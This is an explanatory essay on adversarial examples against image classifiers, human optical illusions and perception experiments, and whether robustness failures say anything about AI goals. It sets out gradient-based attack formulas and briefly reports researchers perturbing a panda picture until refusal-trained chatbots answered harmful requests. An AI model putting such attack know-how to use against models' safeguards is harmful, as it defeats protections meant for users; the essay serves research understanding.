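# Human susceptibility to adversarial perturbations and what it says about AI goals

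## The argument and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "school bus". Researchers have known since 2013 how to make classifiers return the wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong with it. Engineers have developed many defenses, and attackers have got around many of them. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what this implies for AI goals. Some argue that if nobody can get a machine to share the human sense of what a cat looks like, trying to get one to share human aims will probably fail. Others answer that people are easy to fool too, and that being fooled by an optical illusion doesn't show that a person has the wrong goals.

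Stanislav Fort gives the warning at length in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024). Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Fort, a computer vision researcher, sees the same task in both fields, which is to convey to a machine something people have in their heads but cannot write down. In vision, the machine's copy is excellent on ordinary pictures but fails badly on rare ones, which almost never occur by chance but are easy for an attacker to find. Fort expects similar failures in more general systems, and writes that the inability to fix them even in vision "does not bode well" for alignment. A blog post, *reasons not to trust ai* (2026), treats the same weakness as a main piece of evidence that AI systems work with "alien concepts". One reader wondered whether the problem might instead lie in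 sensory processing, which would be easier to fix and less likely to lead to misbehaviour.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argued that good values cannot require perfect resistance to attack, because people don't have it. Any person, however moral, would act badly given some inputs (Pope mentions extreme pain, starvation and exhaustion), but in Pope's view this does not make all of humanity misaligned, the usual word for an AI system whose goals conflict with what its designers or users intended. Pope's examples concern how people act rather than what they perceive. The version of the reply that concerns perception is narrower and, at first sight, easier to defend, because someone taken in by an illusion is wrong about what is there but presumably still wants what they wanted before.

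### How to fool a classifier

A computer stores a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). A classifier combines these with its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to produce a score for each possible label. During training, a formula measures how wrong the scores are. Calculus then gives the gradient of that error, a list showing whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The training program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process many times.

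An attacker can apply the same calculation to the picture. As Zack M. Davis explains in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), the attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to darken or lighten each one slightly to increase the error. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini described the consequence in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024): "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation and intended to make the system reading it give a wrong answer. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

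Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the effect. They searched for the smallest change that would push a picture into a label of their choosing, and got a well-known classifier to label a whole series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

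η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the error. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε. Together, these changes make up the perturbation η. In the standard illustration, a change of about one step on the 0-to-255 scale switches the classifier's label for a picture of a panda from "panda" to "gibbon". Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives the classifier's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

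Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny perturbations can have large effects because many small changes add up. In a toy classifier, the score might be a weighted sum of all 150,528 values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 1 in the direction that raises the score adds about 1,505 to it. Moving each value by 1 in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 4, because most of the changes cancel. Experiments fit this explanation. Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still got half of a set of handwritten digits right after random noise had made them hardly readable, but got none right after adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as strong.

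*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) defines an adversarial perturbation as one that causes a mistake, even if people can see the perturbation. It rejects the definition of an adversarial example as one that people see correctly. Under that definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for humans, so the question of whether people are susceptible would be settled without an experiment.

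### Epsilon and transfer

Epsilon (ε) is the limit on the change. It is defined in two ways that are easy to confuse, but most often it is the most that any one pixel value may change. With a limit of 8, a pixel at 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a pixel at 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values can't go below 0. Many papers divide everything by 255 and write this limit as 8/255. Elsayed and colleagues used a limit of 32 in most of their human trials, which is large enough for people to notice the change on a screen.

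The other version of epsilon limits the total distance between the two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most about 388 apart, and Davis gives about 130 as typical for two different photographs. Shifting every value by 8 steps out of 255 gives a distance of about 12. So an epsilon of 30 in one experiment and an epsilon of 32 in another may describe changes of very different size.

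The methods above need access to the classifier's weights, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. Transfer therefore matters greatly in the human case. It occurs when a perturbation built to fool one system also affects another that its maker had no access to. Szegedy and colleagues built perturbations against one small network and tried them on a second of a different size. The second network mislabelled 20.3% of the pictures, while stronger random noise caused no errors. An attacker can make transfer more likely by optimising against several classifiers at once, since a picture that fools five is more likely to fool a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues optimised pictures against ten classifiers, then showed them to people.

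### Adversarial training and the robustness record

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. The idea is to attack the classifier while it learns, and to train it on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. In the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it, training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

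The term inside the brackets is the most damage an attacker can do to each picture with a perturbation δ no larger than ε. The part outside the brackets represents training, which adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case damage low. A classifier trained this way is called a robustified network.

Adversarial training reduced the share of adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier mislabelled from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely changed the error rate. But when the adversarially trained classifier was wrong, its confidence in the wrong answer still averaged 81.4%. The protection also holds only for the kind and size of change that the training covered.

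What robustified networks learn can also differ from what people see. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robustified networks gave conflicting labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance, on the pictures built to set it against another network. The majority choice of other participants matched people's choices 85% to 87% of the time. The test is severe because the pictures target the networks being tested. Seventeen other networks that were not used to make the pictures matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, still less often than the majority choice of other participants did.

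The robustness record is the history of attacks on AI systems, defences against them, and new attacks that broke those defences. Much of it is embarrassing. Many early defences worked by hiding the gradient from the attacker, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts how stronger attacks bypassed them. In 2020 researchers introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to stop defenders from testing their defences only against weak attacks. Carlini's talk describes a later case from a leading computer security conference, in which a defended classifier scored 92% on ordinary pictures and higher when its authors attacked it. Carlini suspected that their attack was pushing the wrong way, so he changed one character of the code to reverse it, and the score fell to 5%.

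*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 robustified networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with changes of up to 8 per pixel value. The most robust network labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The average under attack is 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered pictures, so the most robust network is less accurate when there is no attack. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the Communications of the ACM article *When Images Fool AI Models* that the field had seen no significant breakthrough in five years.

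People already disagreed in 2018 about how far the weakness could be cured. In a comment that Davis quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, predicted that machines learning from human-labelled examples would keep "weird squiggles" in what they learned, of the sort adversarial examples expose. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably make a large enough network robust, given enough data. A best score of 75% does not show which of them was right.

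Adversarial attacks have since gone beyond making models mislabel inputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, may repeat the cycle of flawed defences with higher stakes. *Communications of the ACM* describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted the pixels of a panda picture until chatbots that had learned to refuse harmful requests answered them.

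### Beliefs, goals and the four steps

A belief is what an agent takes to be true of its situation, and a goal is what it is trying to bring about. The same act can come from a false belief or a bad goal. Suppose a woman leaves a café with a stranger's umbrella because she thinks it is hers. A thief would have done the same thing, so the stranger can't tell her mistake from theft until someone corrects her belief. If she sees the name on the handle, she will return the umbrella, which a thief would not do.

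With that distinction in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Small or contrived changes to what people see can lead them into perceptual error.
2. Their goals do not change when this happens.
3. So perceptual fragility, the tendency to misjudge what is there when the input has certain alterations or arrangements, can exist together with sound goals.
4. So a robustness record alone is weak evidence about an AI system's motivations.

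Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims about people. The evidence for step 1 is optical illusions and experiments like the one by Elsayed and colleagues, who showed people perturbed pictures for a fraction of a second. Step 2 can also be tested by observation, at least in principle, because it would count against step 2 if an illusion changed what a person wanted.

Step 3 is an inference from steps 1 and 2. Psychologists call this pattern, in which one capacity fails while another stays sound, a dissociation, and they take it as evidence that the two capacities are separate. One clear case would be enough to support step 3, because the claim is only that this combination can exist.

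Step 4 is also an inference, and the only step that mentions AI. It concerns the strength of evidence. A record of systems being fooled is weak evidence about their motivation if systems with good goals would have much the same record as systems with bad ones, and stronger evidence the more the two records would differ. Someone can accept all four steps and still think, on other grounds, that AI systems are probably misaligned.

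## Optical illusions: errors that persist when the viewer knows better

### Two illusions, step by step

The Müller-Lyer figure, from 1889, consists of two straight lines of the same length. The first line has two short fins at each end that fold back over it, like an arrow with a head at both ends. On the second line, the fins flare outwards. Most people report that the second line is longer, but the apparent difference goes away if they cover the fins.

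In the best-known explanation, proposed in the 1960s by the psychologist Richard Gregory, the fins act as clues to depth. The edges of the ceiling and floor flare outwards from the far corner of a room, while the edges of a building's roof and base fold back from its near corner. If a far edge and a near edge take up the same length on the retina, the far one must be longer, so the visual system scales it up. A flat page has no depth, so this scaling produces an error. In cross-cultural studies from the same decade, people who grew up among few straight walls and corners tended to see a smaller difference, which fits this account. But the illusion persists when the fins are replaced by small circles, which don't look like corners. There may be no single explanation for every such figure, as *Ebbinghaus, Müller-Lyer, and Ponzo* cites several studies that point to different mechanisms for different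 illusions of size.

Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, published the checker shadow illusion in 1995. His picture shows a board of light and dark squares, with a cylinder that casts a shadow across part of it. Square A is a dark square in full light, and square B is a light square inside the shadow. The two squares are the same grey on the page, but B looks much lighter.

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on it and what share it reflects. Suppose the dark squares reflect 30% of the light and the light squares 60%, and the shadow cuts the light by half. A, a dark square outside the shadow, then sends 30% of full light to the eye, and B, a light square inside it, sends 60% of half, which is also 30%. To judge the squares' actual shades, a viewer has to correct for the shadow, and the visual system does this effortlessly. In *Illusions in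 Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) attribute the effect to how people interpret shadows and solid surfaces, together with brightness constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same shade under different lighting. If the viewer covers the image with a sheet of paper that has a hole over each square, hiding the shadow and the rest of the board, the squares match. B looks lighter again as soon as the viewer takes the paper away.

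### The viewer who has measured

Suppose a carpenter wants two rails of equal length, and someone has drawn Müller-Lyer fins at the ends of each. Judging by eye, she would shorten the rail that looks longer. She measures both, finds that each is 40 cm, and leaves them alone. The rail with the flared fins still looks longer to her, however many times she measures it. Measuring changed her belief and therefore her behaviour, but it didn't change how the rails look or her aim of having equal rails.

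Most mistakes are less clear examples because they end when the person learns the truth. The woman who takes a stranger's umbrella stops being mistaken as soon as she reads the name on the handle, so nobody can watch her act well while the mistake continues. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after the viewer learns they are equal, and an observer can see that the viewer acts sensibly anyway. The carpenter left the rails alone once she had measured them, which she would not have done if the fins had made her want unequal rails.

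The carpenter is also an easy case, because nobody would expect a pair of fins to change what she wants. The observation is informal, and a proper test would need a record of her choices before, during and after the error. She also escapes the error only because she has a second source of information and trusts it over her eyes. A simple image classifier gets one picture and has nothing to check it against, so it has no equivalent of knowing better.

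### Whether beliefs can get into vision

In his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an influential explanation of why illusions persist even when the viewer knows the truth. He argued that perception is carried out by modules, specialised systems that work quickly and automatically, using limited information. The visual module follows its own rules and has no access to the person's other beliefs. On this view, the carpenter's measurement never reaches the part of her brain that produces the illusion.

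Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, defended a more exact version of this idea, called cognitive impenetrability. He applied it only to early vision, the stage that works out surfaces and shapes before the viewer recognises what they belong to. He argued that this stage has no access to the viewer's expectations, knowledge or "utilities" (roughly, what the viewer wants). Beliefs can still have an effect before this stage, by directing attention to one part of a scene, and after it, when the viewer decides what the object is. Pylyshyn's opponents were psychologists in a tradition that goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz and that Jerome Bruner revived in the 1950s. They thought perception works like science, combining partial clues from the world with what the person already knows and expects.

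Critics made two objections to the claim. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, replied that early vision is at best one component of perception, so belief might influence perception as a whole even if it does not influence early vision. Schyns (1999), in *The case for cognitive penetrability*, argued that belief partly influences early vision itself. His example was the perception of scale, roughly whether a viewer picks up the coarse or the fine detail of an image.

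The persistence of the Müller-Lyer illusion is good evidence that beliefs rarely change what people see, but weaker evidence that beliefs have no access to the visual system. A visual system that did consult beliefs would produce the same persistent illusion if it gave one tape measurement very little weight against a lifetime of looking at corners.

For the question about goals, the direction of influence matters more than who is right in this debate. Impenetrability means that beliefs and wants don't affect early vision. Step 2 of the argument depends on the reverse, that errors in vision don't affect wants, and Pylyshyn's thesis doesn't cover that. An advertisement, for example, could change what someone wants even if their early vision were completely closed to their beliefs and wants.

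### The eye and the hand

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger with small circles around it than with large ones. *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand* (Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale, 1995) is the source of a well-known claim that the illusion affects what people see but not how they grasp. In the experiment, 14 people were asked to pick up one of two thin discs, which served as the central circles of two such figures placed side by side. As people reach for an object, they open their finger and thumb to a gap that depends on its size, so the gap before contact gives an estimate of the size that the movement relied on. It largely followed the true size of the disc, even though the illusion strongly affected what people said they saw. The finding became central evidence for Melvyn Goodale and David Milner's theory that the brain has two visual systems, one for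 conscious perception and one for guiding action.

The hand was not immune to the illusion. *Grasping Visual Illusions*, by Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues, reports that the illusion shifted people's judgements by 2.5 mm and their grip by 1.6 mm. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* notes that scientists often cite the experiment as proof of immunity, although the effect on grip was about 65% of the effect on judgement.

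Franz and colleagues thought even the remaining difference came from the design. People judging size compared two discs directly, one surrounded by small circles and one by large, but they dealt with only one disc when grasping. To make the tasks match, the researchers showed 26 people one figure at a time. In one task people adjusted a circle on a screen to match the disc, and in the other they picked the disc up while wearing glasses that turned opaque as soon as the hand moved. The illusion was equally strong in both. In a follow-up experiment on judgements alone, comparing the discs directly produced an illusion about 50% larger than the sum of the effects measured one figure at a time. Dividing the original 2.5 mm effect on judgements by 1.5 to correct for this gives about 1.7 mm, close to the 1.6 mm effect on grip.

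Supporters of the two-systems theory had another explanation for the effect on grip. Small circles usually sit so close to the disc that the fingers don't fit in the gap, and the hand may open wider to avoid them as obstacles. *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 144 people in four laboratories, using a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection. In the standard figures, people opened their grip to 69.12 mm with small circles near the disc and 67.97 mm with large circles further away. After a correction for how strongly each measure responds to real changes in size, the effects on grip and on perception were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.94).

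The decisive comparison swapped the distances, placing large circles close to the disc and small circles far from it. The large circles should then produce the wider grip if the circles act as obstacles, whereas the small circles should still produce it if the illusion is at work. The small circles did produce the wider grip, at 68.53 mm compared with 68.03 mm for the large circles. Kopiske and colleagues also gave each person two discs of different sizes, chosen to look equal in their surroundings. One disc was 3.9% larger than the other on average, but people's grip and perceived size each differed by only about 1%.

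Robert Whitwell and Goodale argued in a published reply that only paired figures can test the theory. In *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (2016), Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues answered that Goodale's own group had earlier used single figures and treated the results as compelling. In *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (2023), Whitwell, Garach and colleagues tested paired figures again with 24 people. The discs had to differ by 2.6 mm on average before they looked the same size. When people held up finger and thumb to show how large one disc seemed, the illusion changed the gap by about the same amount. When they reached for the disc, the illusion had no detectable effect. The single-figure result rests on a much larger sample and looks secure, but whether the illusion affects grasping with paired figures is still an open question.

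Results with other illusions are just as mixed:

- In *Effects of visual illusions on grasping*, the Müller-Lyer figure clearly affected the grip of 16 people.
- Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020), in *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, used an illusion that shifted judgements by about 10% and grip not at all. They suggest that the hand aims for positions on the object's edge, not for a size, and that the Ebbinghaus figure is unusual because it distorts perceived positions too.
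- In *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping*, people opened their hands wider for the longer of two objects, although a misleading background made it look shorter. When they indicated its length by hand, they followed the illusion.
- Bruno and Uccelli (2024), in *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing*, found that an illusion of size could affect grip, leave it alone or even reverse, depending partly on whether people had seen or felt the object that caused it.

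"The eye but not the hand" does not support step 2. Even if it is true, the split is within vision, between conscious sight and the sight that guides the fingers, and neither is a goal. The rule that people followed in the paired-figure experiments is less famous but more relevant. For example, they had to take the left disc if the two looked the same size and the right disc if they looked different. In the experiment by Whitwell and colleagues, 92% of choices matched the illusory sizes. People kept following the rule, but it led them to the wrong disc because they saw the sizes wrongly. This resembles the umbrella case, in which a false appearance and a steady aim produce a wrong act, although an experimenter's rule is a very minimal kind of aim.

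Much of the original difference between the illusion's effect on perceived size and its effect on grip may have come from comparing two tasks that differed in more than one way. Other apparent dissociations could have the same problem, so anyone who claims that perception failed while goals stayed sound has to test both in comparable ways.

### Whether illusions are adversarial examples

Classic optical illusions fit the definition of an adversarial perturbation poorly. Elsayed and colleagues point out that these illusions are not small changes to natural images, and that people don't make them by optimising a model's error. The Müller-Lyer figure, for example, is drawn from scratch rather than made by altering an existing image.

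It isn't clear that people who see squares A and B in the checker shadow illusion as different shades are wrong. The squares match if the question is about the ink on the page, but not if it is about the board in the picture, where one square is light and the other is dark. People see the shades of the board, which are nearly always the useful ones to know. The classifier that labels a panda "gibbon" is different, because "gibbon" isn't the right answer to any reasonable question about the image.

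Other illusions also come from processing that usually helps. People see exaggerated contrast where a light area meets a dark one, an effect called Mach bands, and Yang and colleagues note that it helps radiologists find faint boundaries between tissues. *Reduced influence of perceptual context in mild traumatic brain injury* reports that people with such injuries judged the Ebbinghaus circles more accurately than healthy people did. The two groups did about equally well on circles without surroundings, so the injured group's greater accuracy on the illusion was, if anything, a sign of impairment.

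Writers on web forums about AI have debated a looser comparison, in which illusions are what machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution errors, meaning failures on inputs unlike those that shaped the system. On this account, the visual cortex compresses the signal from the eyes using assumptions that nearly always hold, and an illusion is a picture for which they fail. This would explain why the Müller-Lyer effect varies with the surroundings people grew up in. It works less well for the checker shadow, because people see shadows on patterned floors every day. The unusual part of that illusion is the question viewers are asked, since people rarely need to know how much light a square sends to the eye.

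Optimisation can produce illusions. Communications of the ACM's *Fooling You, Fooling Me* describes an experiment by Lana Sinapayen and Eiji Watanabe in which one AI system generated patterns and a second, trained to predict the next frame of a video, scored how strongly each still pattern seemed to move. The first system used the scores to improve its patterns. The second had been trained only on head-camera video of Disneyland, which included no illusions. When the researchers showed the finished patterns to a few people, many appeared to move, but others did not. Some closely resembled illusions that humans had discovered decades earlier. This is a form of transfer from a network to human vision, but the patterns are new images, not slight alterations of existing ones.

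Illusions are enough for step 1, which requires only contrived inputs that cause perceptual errors in people. But they differ from the errors that adversarial perturbations cause in classifiers. An illusion typically changes how long or dark something looks by a modest amount, in the same direction for most people, while a perturbation can change a classifier's answer from one animal to another with the picture hardly changed. A sceptic can therefore accept all the known illusions and still think that people have no weakness of that kind.

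### Which illusions AI models share

Some networks show human illusions that nobody trained them to have. Yang and colleagues review studies in which classifiers trained only to recognise objects in photographs gave responses that resembled human illusions of brightness and size. Communications of the ACM reports that a network developed by Watanabe's team responded much as people do to the "rotating snakes", a still picture that seems to turn. Alexandra Gomez-Villa and colleagues in Barcelona found some human-like illusions of colour and brightness in a diffusion model, a program that makes pictures by removing noise step by step. A likely reason is that brains and networks both learn from natural scenes and have to extract what matters from limited input. These results give some support to step 4, because if a program that only labels photographs has the same bias as a person, we can infer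 very little from the bias about what either is trying to achieve.

Chatbots' responses to illusions are harder to interpret, because their training text also discusses illusions. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes informal tests of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave it a photograph of sashimi under a blue filter, and it called the fish pink, as people do. The photograph had never been online, so the model could not have memorised an answer. In a more systematic study of four other models from 2023, answers matched human perception only about 16% of the time on average, though larger models came closer.

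A better test uses pictures that look like famous illusions but contain no trick. One picture shows two arcs arranged as in a textbook illusion, but one arc really is longer. People spot this easily. According to Yang and colleagues, early models almost always called such pictures genuine illusions, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL-7B still did so about half the time. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were wrong more often when the question began with "In this illusion". These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

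The chatbots' errors are nearly the reverse of the pattern that interested Fodor. The carpenter can't help seeing a difference between rails she knows are equal, whereas the chatbots were shown a real difference and answered from what they had learned about illusions. Yang and colleagues classify such errors, along with sensitivity to tiny changes in pixels, as illusions that only AI has. That claim is too strong for the pixel changes, because perturbations built to fool classifiers also shift what people report after a brief look.

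## The experiment with briefly shown images

Before 2018, researchers generally assumed that perturbations built to fool classifiers had no effect on people, but nobody had tested this thoroughly. Elsayed and colleagues at Google Brain thought either answer would be useful. If the brain could resist such perturbations, engineers would know that a resistant system is possible and could look for the mechanism. If the brain could not, engineers might do better to build systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are easy to fool.

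### Making the pictures

The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many people couldn't identify some of its thousand categories, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", so the researchers merged some of the categories into six familiar ones, in three pairs: cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. They calculated a network's probability for "dog" by adding its probabilities for all the breeds.

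The researchers wanted each picture to fool all ten of the networks they attacked, so they optimised the geometric mean of the networks' probabilities for the wrong answer. Suppose nine networks give the wrong answer, "cat", a probability of 90% and the tenth gives it 0.1%. The ordinary average is 81%, so an attack could score well on it without fooling the tenth network. The geometric mean is only about 46%, and raising the tenth network's probability would increase it most.

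The attack repeated Goodfellow and colleagues' single step many times, with a smaller change each time:

Xₙ = clip(Xₙ₋₁ − α · sign(∇J), X − ε, X + ε)

X is the original photograph and Xₙ is the picture after n steps. J is now the error measured against the label the attacker wants, and the minus sign means that each step lowers it. With α set at 2, every pixel value moves by 2 per step. The clip function pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. With ε set at 32, a pixel value needs at least 16 steps to reach the limit. The team then scaled up any perturbation that fell short of the limit, so that all had the same size, and kept only pictures that fooled all ten networks.

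Each network also had an extra first layer that imitated the eye by blurring each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre. People see sharply only in about the central five degrees of their visual field, and resolution falls towards the edges. Without the blur, a perturbation might fool a network through fine detail in a corner that a person looking at the middle would never notice. The amount of blur was based on measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. The attack could calculate gradients through this layer, so it put its changes where a viewer could see them.

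The layer may not have mattered much. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong increase in the effect on people when they added it. Their team included all seven of the 2018 researchers.

### What the participants did

The 38 participants came from the researchers' own institute but had no part in the team's projects. They sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and looked at a cross in the middle. After half a second to a second, a picture about 15 cm wide appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten masks, which were high-contrast random patterns, followed for 20 milliseconds each. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog", with no option for "neither" or "not sure". Each session used one pair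 of labels, and each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

Some of the pictures were unaltered, to measure how often people make mistakes just because the pictures appear so briefly. Others carried a perturbation designed to produce the opposite answer, such as a dog altered so that networks classify it as a cat. More errors on these would be only weak evidence that the perturbation misleads people as it misleads networks, because almost any speckling makes a photograph harder to recognize at a glance.

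To deal with this, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and nearly the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the dog underneath. Networks are very sensitive to that alignment. The team tested the pictures on two networks that had not been used to make them, one of which was robustified. These networks gave the attacker's label to between 57% and 89% of the pictures when the perturbation was the right way up, depending on the pair, and to at most 1.5% when it was upside down. If people also did worse with the perturbation the right way up, the amount of speckling could not be the reason.

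Even that result would not show that people had seen anything like a cat, because with only two buttons, people who are less sure of "dog" press "cat" more often anyway. In the "false" condition, the researchers took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards one of the two categories with a slightly higher limit of 40, and still made people choose between the two. Neither answer was right, so they counted how often people chose the category that the perturbation was aimed at. They aimed half of these pictures at each category, so someone who guessed, or who pressed "dog" every time, would match the target about half the time.

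### The results

In the false condition, people chose the target category significantly more than half the time in all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spider or snake, weaker for cat or dog, and weakest for broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations evidently carried some information about the target category that people could use after seeing an image for a fifteenth of a second.

In a forced choice, people may pick a label without seeing that object in the image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed how much the result can depend on the options. They used a different kind of adversarial image, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, and asked people to pick one of four labels for each. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of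 the images. When the alternatives also shared some obvious feature with the pattern, such as its colour, agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who pressed "snake" for a perturbed aeroplane may likewise have noticed only a wavy line.

When the right answer was available, people were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on the clean ones. They were also less accurate than on the pictures with flipped perturbations, which is the more important comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), reports how many participants showed this difference. The table gives those counts and p, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if flipping the perturbation had no effect on people. The last two rows give the attack's success against the two networks not used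 to make the pictures.

| | Cat or dog | Spider or snake | Broccoli or cabbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 24 | 32 |
| Less accurate on perturbed than on flipped | 22 (63%) | 16 (67%) | 23 (72%) |
| p for the average difference | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Ordinary network fooled | 87% | 85% | 57% |
| Robustified network fooled | 89% | 87% | 74% |

Many people took part in more than one pair, so there were 91 comparisons. In 61 of them, about two thirds, the participant did worse when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was flipped. In the rest, the perturbation did no more measurable harm than its flipped copy. The spider and snake pair showed the strongest bias in the false condition but the weakest evidence here, perhaps only because it had the fewest participants.

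Veerabadran and colleagues later analysed the same data with the three pairs combined. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 more errors per hundred images.

The effect on people is real but modest. It appears even against a control that uses the same perturbation turned upside down. The networks make almost no errors on the control images, but they get most pictures wrong when the perturbation is the right way up. In slides for a September 2018 talk, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, Elsayed noted that people are much more robust than the networks even when they have so little time. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) similarly reported from later experiments that people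 still clearly see what the original image showed, whereas machines no longer identify it.

The result supports step 1 of the argument about goals, that small changes to what people see can lead them into error. It has no bearing on step 2, because the researchers measured button presses and response times, not what the participants wanted.

The conference reviewers of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues raised some doubts about the design. One asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button, since the researchers assigned the answers to the buttons at random for each session. The published version mentions labels next to the buttons and practice trials with feedback. In any case, people should be about as likely to press the wrong button when the perturbation is flipped as when it is upright. Another reviewer suspected that cats and dogs simply look alike when shown briefly. They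 may well, but they look equally alike whichever way up the perturbation is. The same reviewer objected that people don't normally see the world under a time limit, and the experiment had no control for that.

### Why the researchers limited the time

The time limit was there partly to make a small effect measurable. Given a few seconds, people label almost every photograph of a cat or dog correctly, so a faint hint of "cat" in a picture of a dog would change nobody's answer, even if the visual system had registered it. With 63 milliseconds, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures. Many of their decisions are close, so a faint hint can change some of them.

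The other reason for showing the images briefly was to limit feedback in the brain. The ten networks are feedforward, which means that information passes through their layers once, from the picture to the label. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and feedback lets later stages influence earlier ones. A short exposure followed by masks should leave little time for more than one forward pass. Elsayed and colleagues hoped that this would make the participants more like the networks, and so easier to fool with the same pictures.

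Physiological evidence suggests that masks work this way. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* reviews recordings from single cells in V1, the area of the cortex where most signals from the eyes first arrive. In primates, the masks generally spared the cells' early response but suppressed activity that came more than about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Only this later activity correlated with reports of seeing the picture. In the 2018 experiment, the first mask appeared after 63 or 71 milliseconds, before that later period.

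Researchers still disagree about how masks work. *Beyond core object recognition* lists three accounts. A mask might interrupt feedback, its signal might travel by a faster route and catch up with the picture's signal, or it might set off inhibition between neighbouring cells. *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* argues against the feedback account. Cells in the visual system fire a second burst when a picture disappears, and a mask that follows the picture suppresses this burst. The paper argues that feedback does not cause the burst, because the burst's timing depends on how long the picture stayed on the screen.

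Many researchers still use masks for this purpose. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used them to separate feedforward activity in the human brain from later activity. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* used them to compare people with feedforward networks, and treated human vision as mostly feedforward even at 200 milliseconds.

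In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) tested whether people make mistakes like those of networks when they see images only briefly. They showed people pictures, some of them blurred or noisy, for between 8 and 267 milliseconds, followed by a mask. People then had 800 milliseconds to choose among eight categories on a touchscreen. The researchers measured how much people and ten networks overlapped in which pictures they got wrong, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. The overlap never rose above 0.4, the level already known from longer exposures. If feedback explained why human errors differ from those of networks, the overlap should have peaked at some short exposure.

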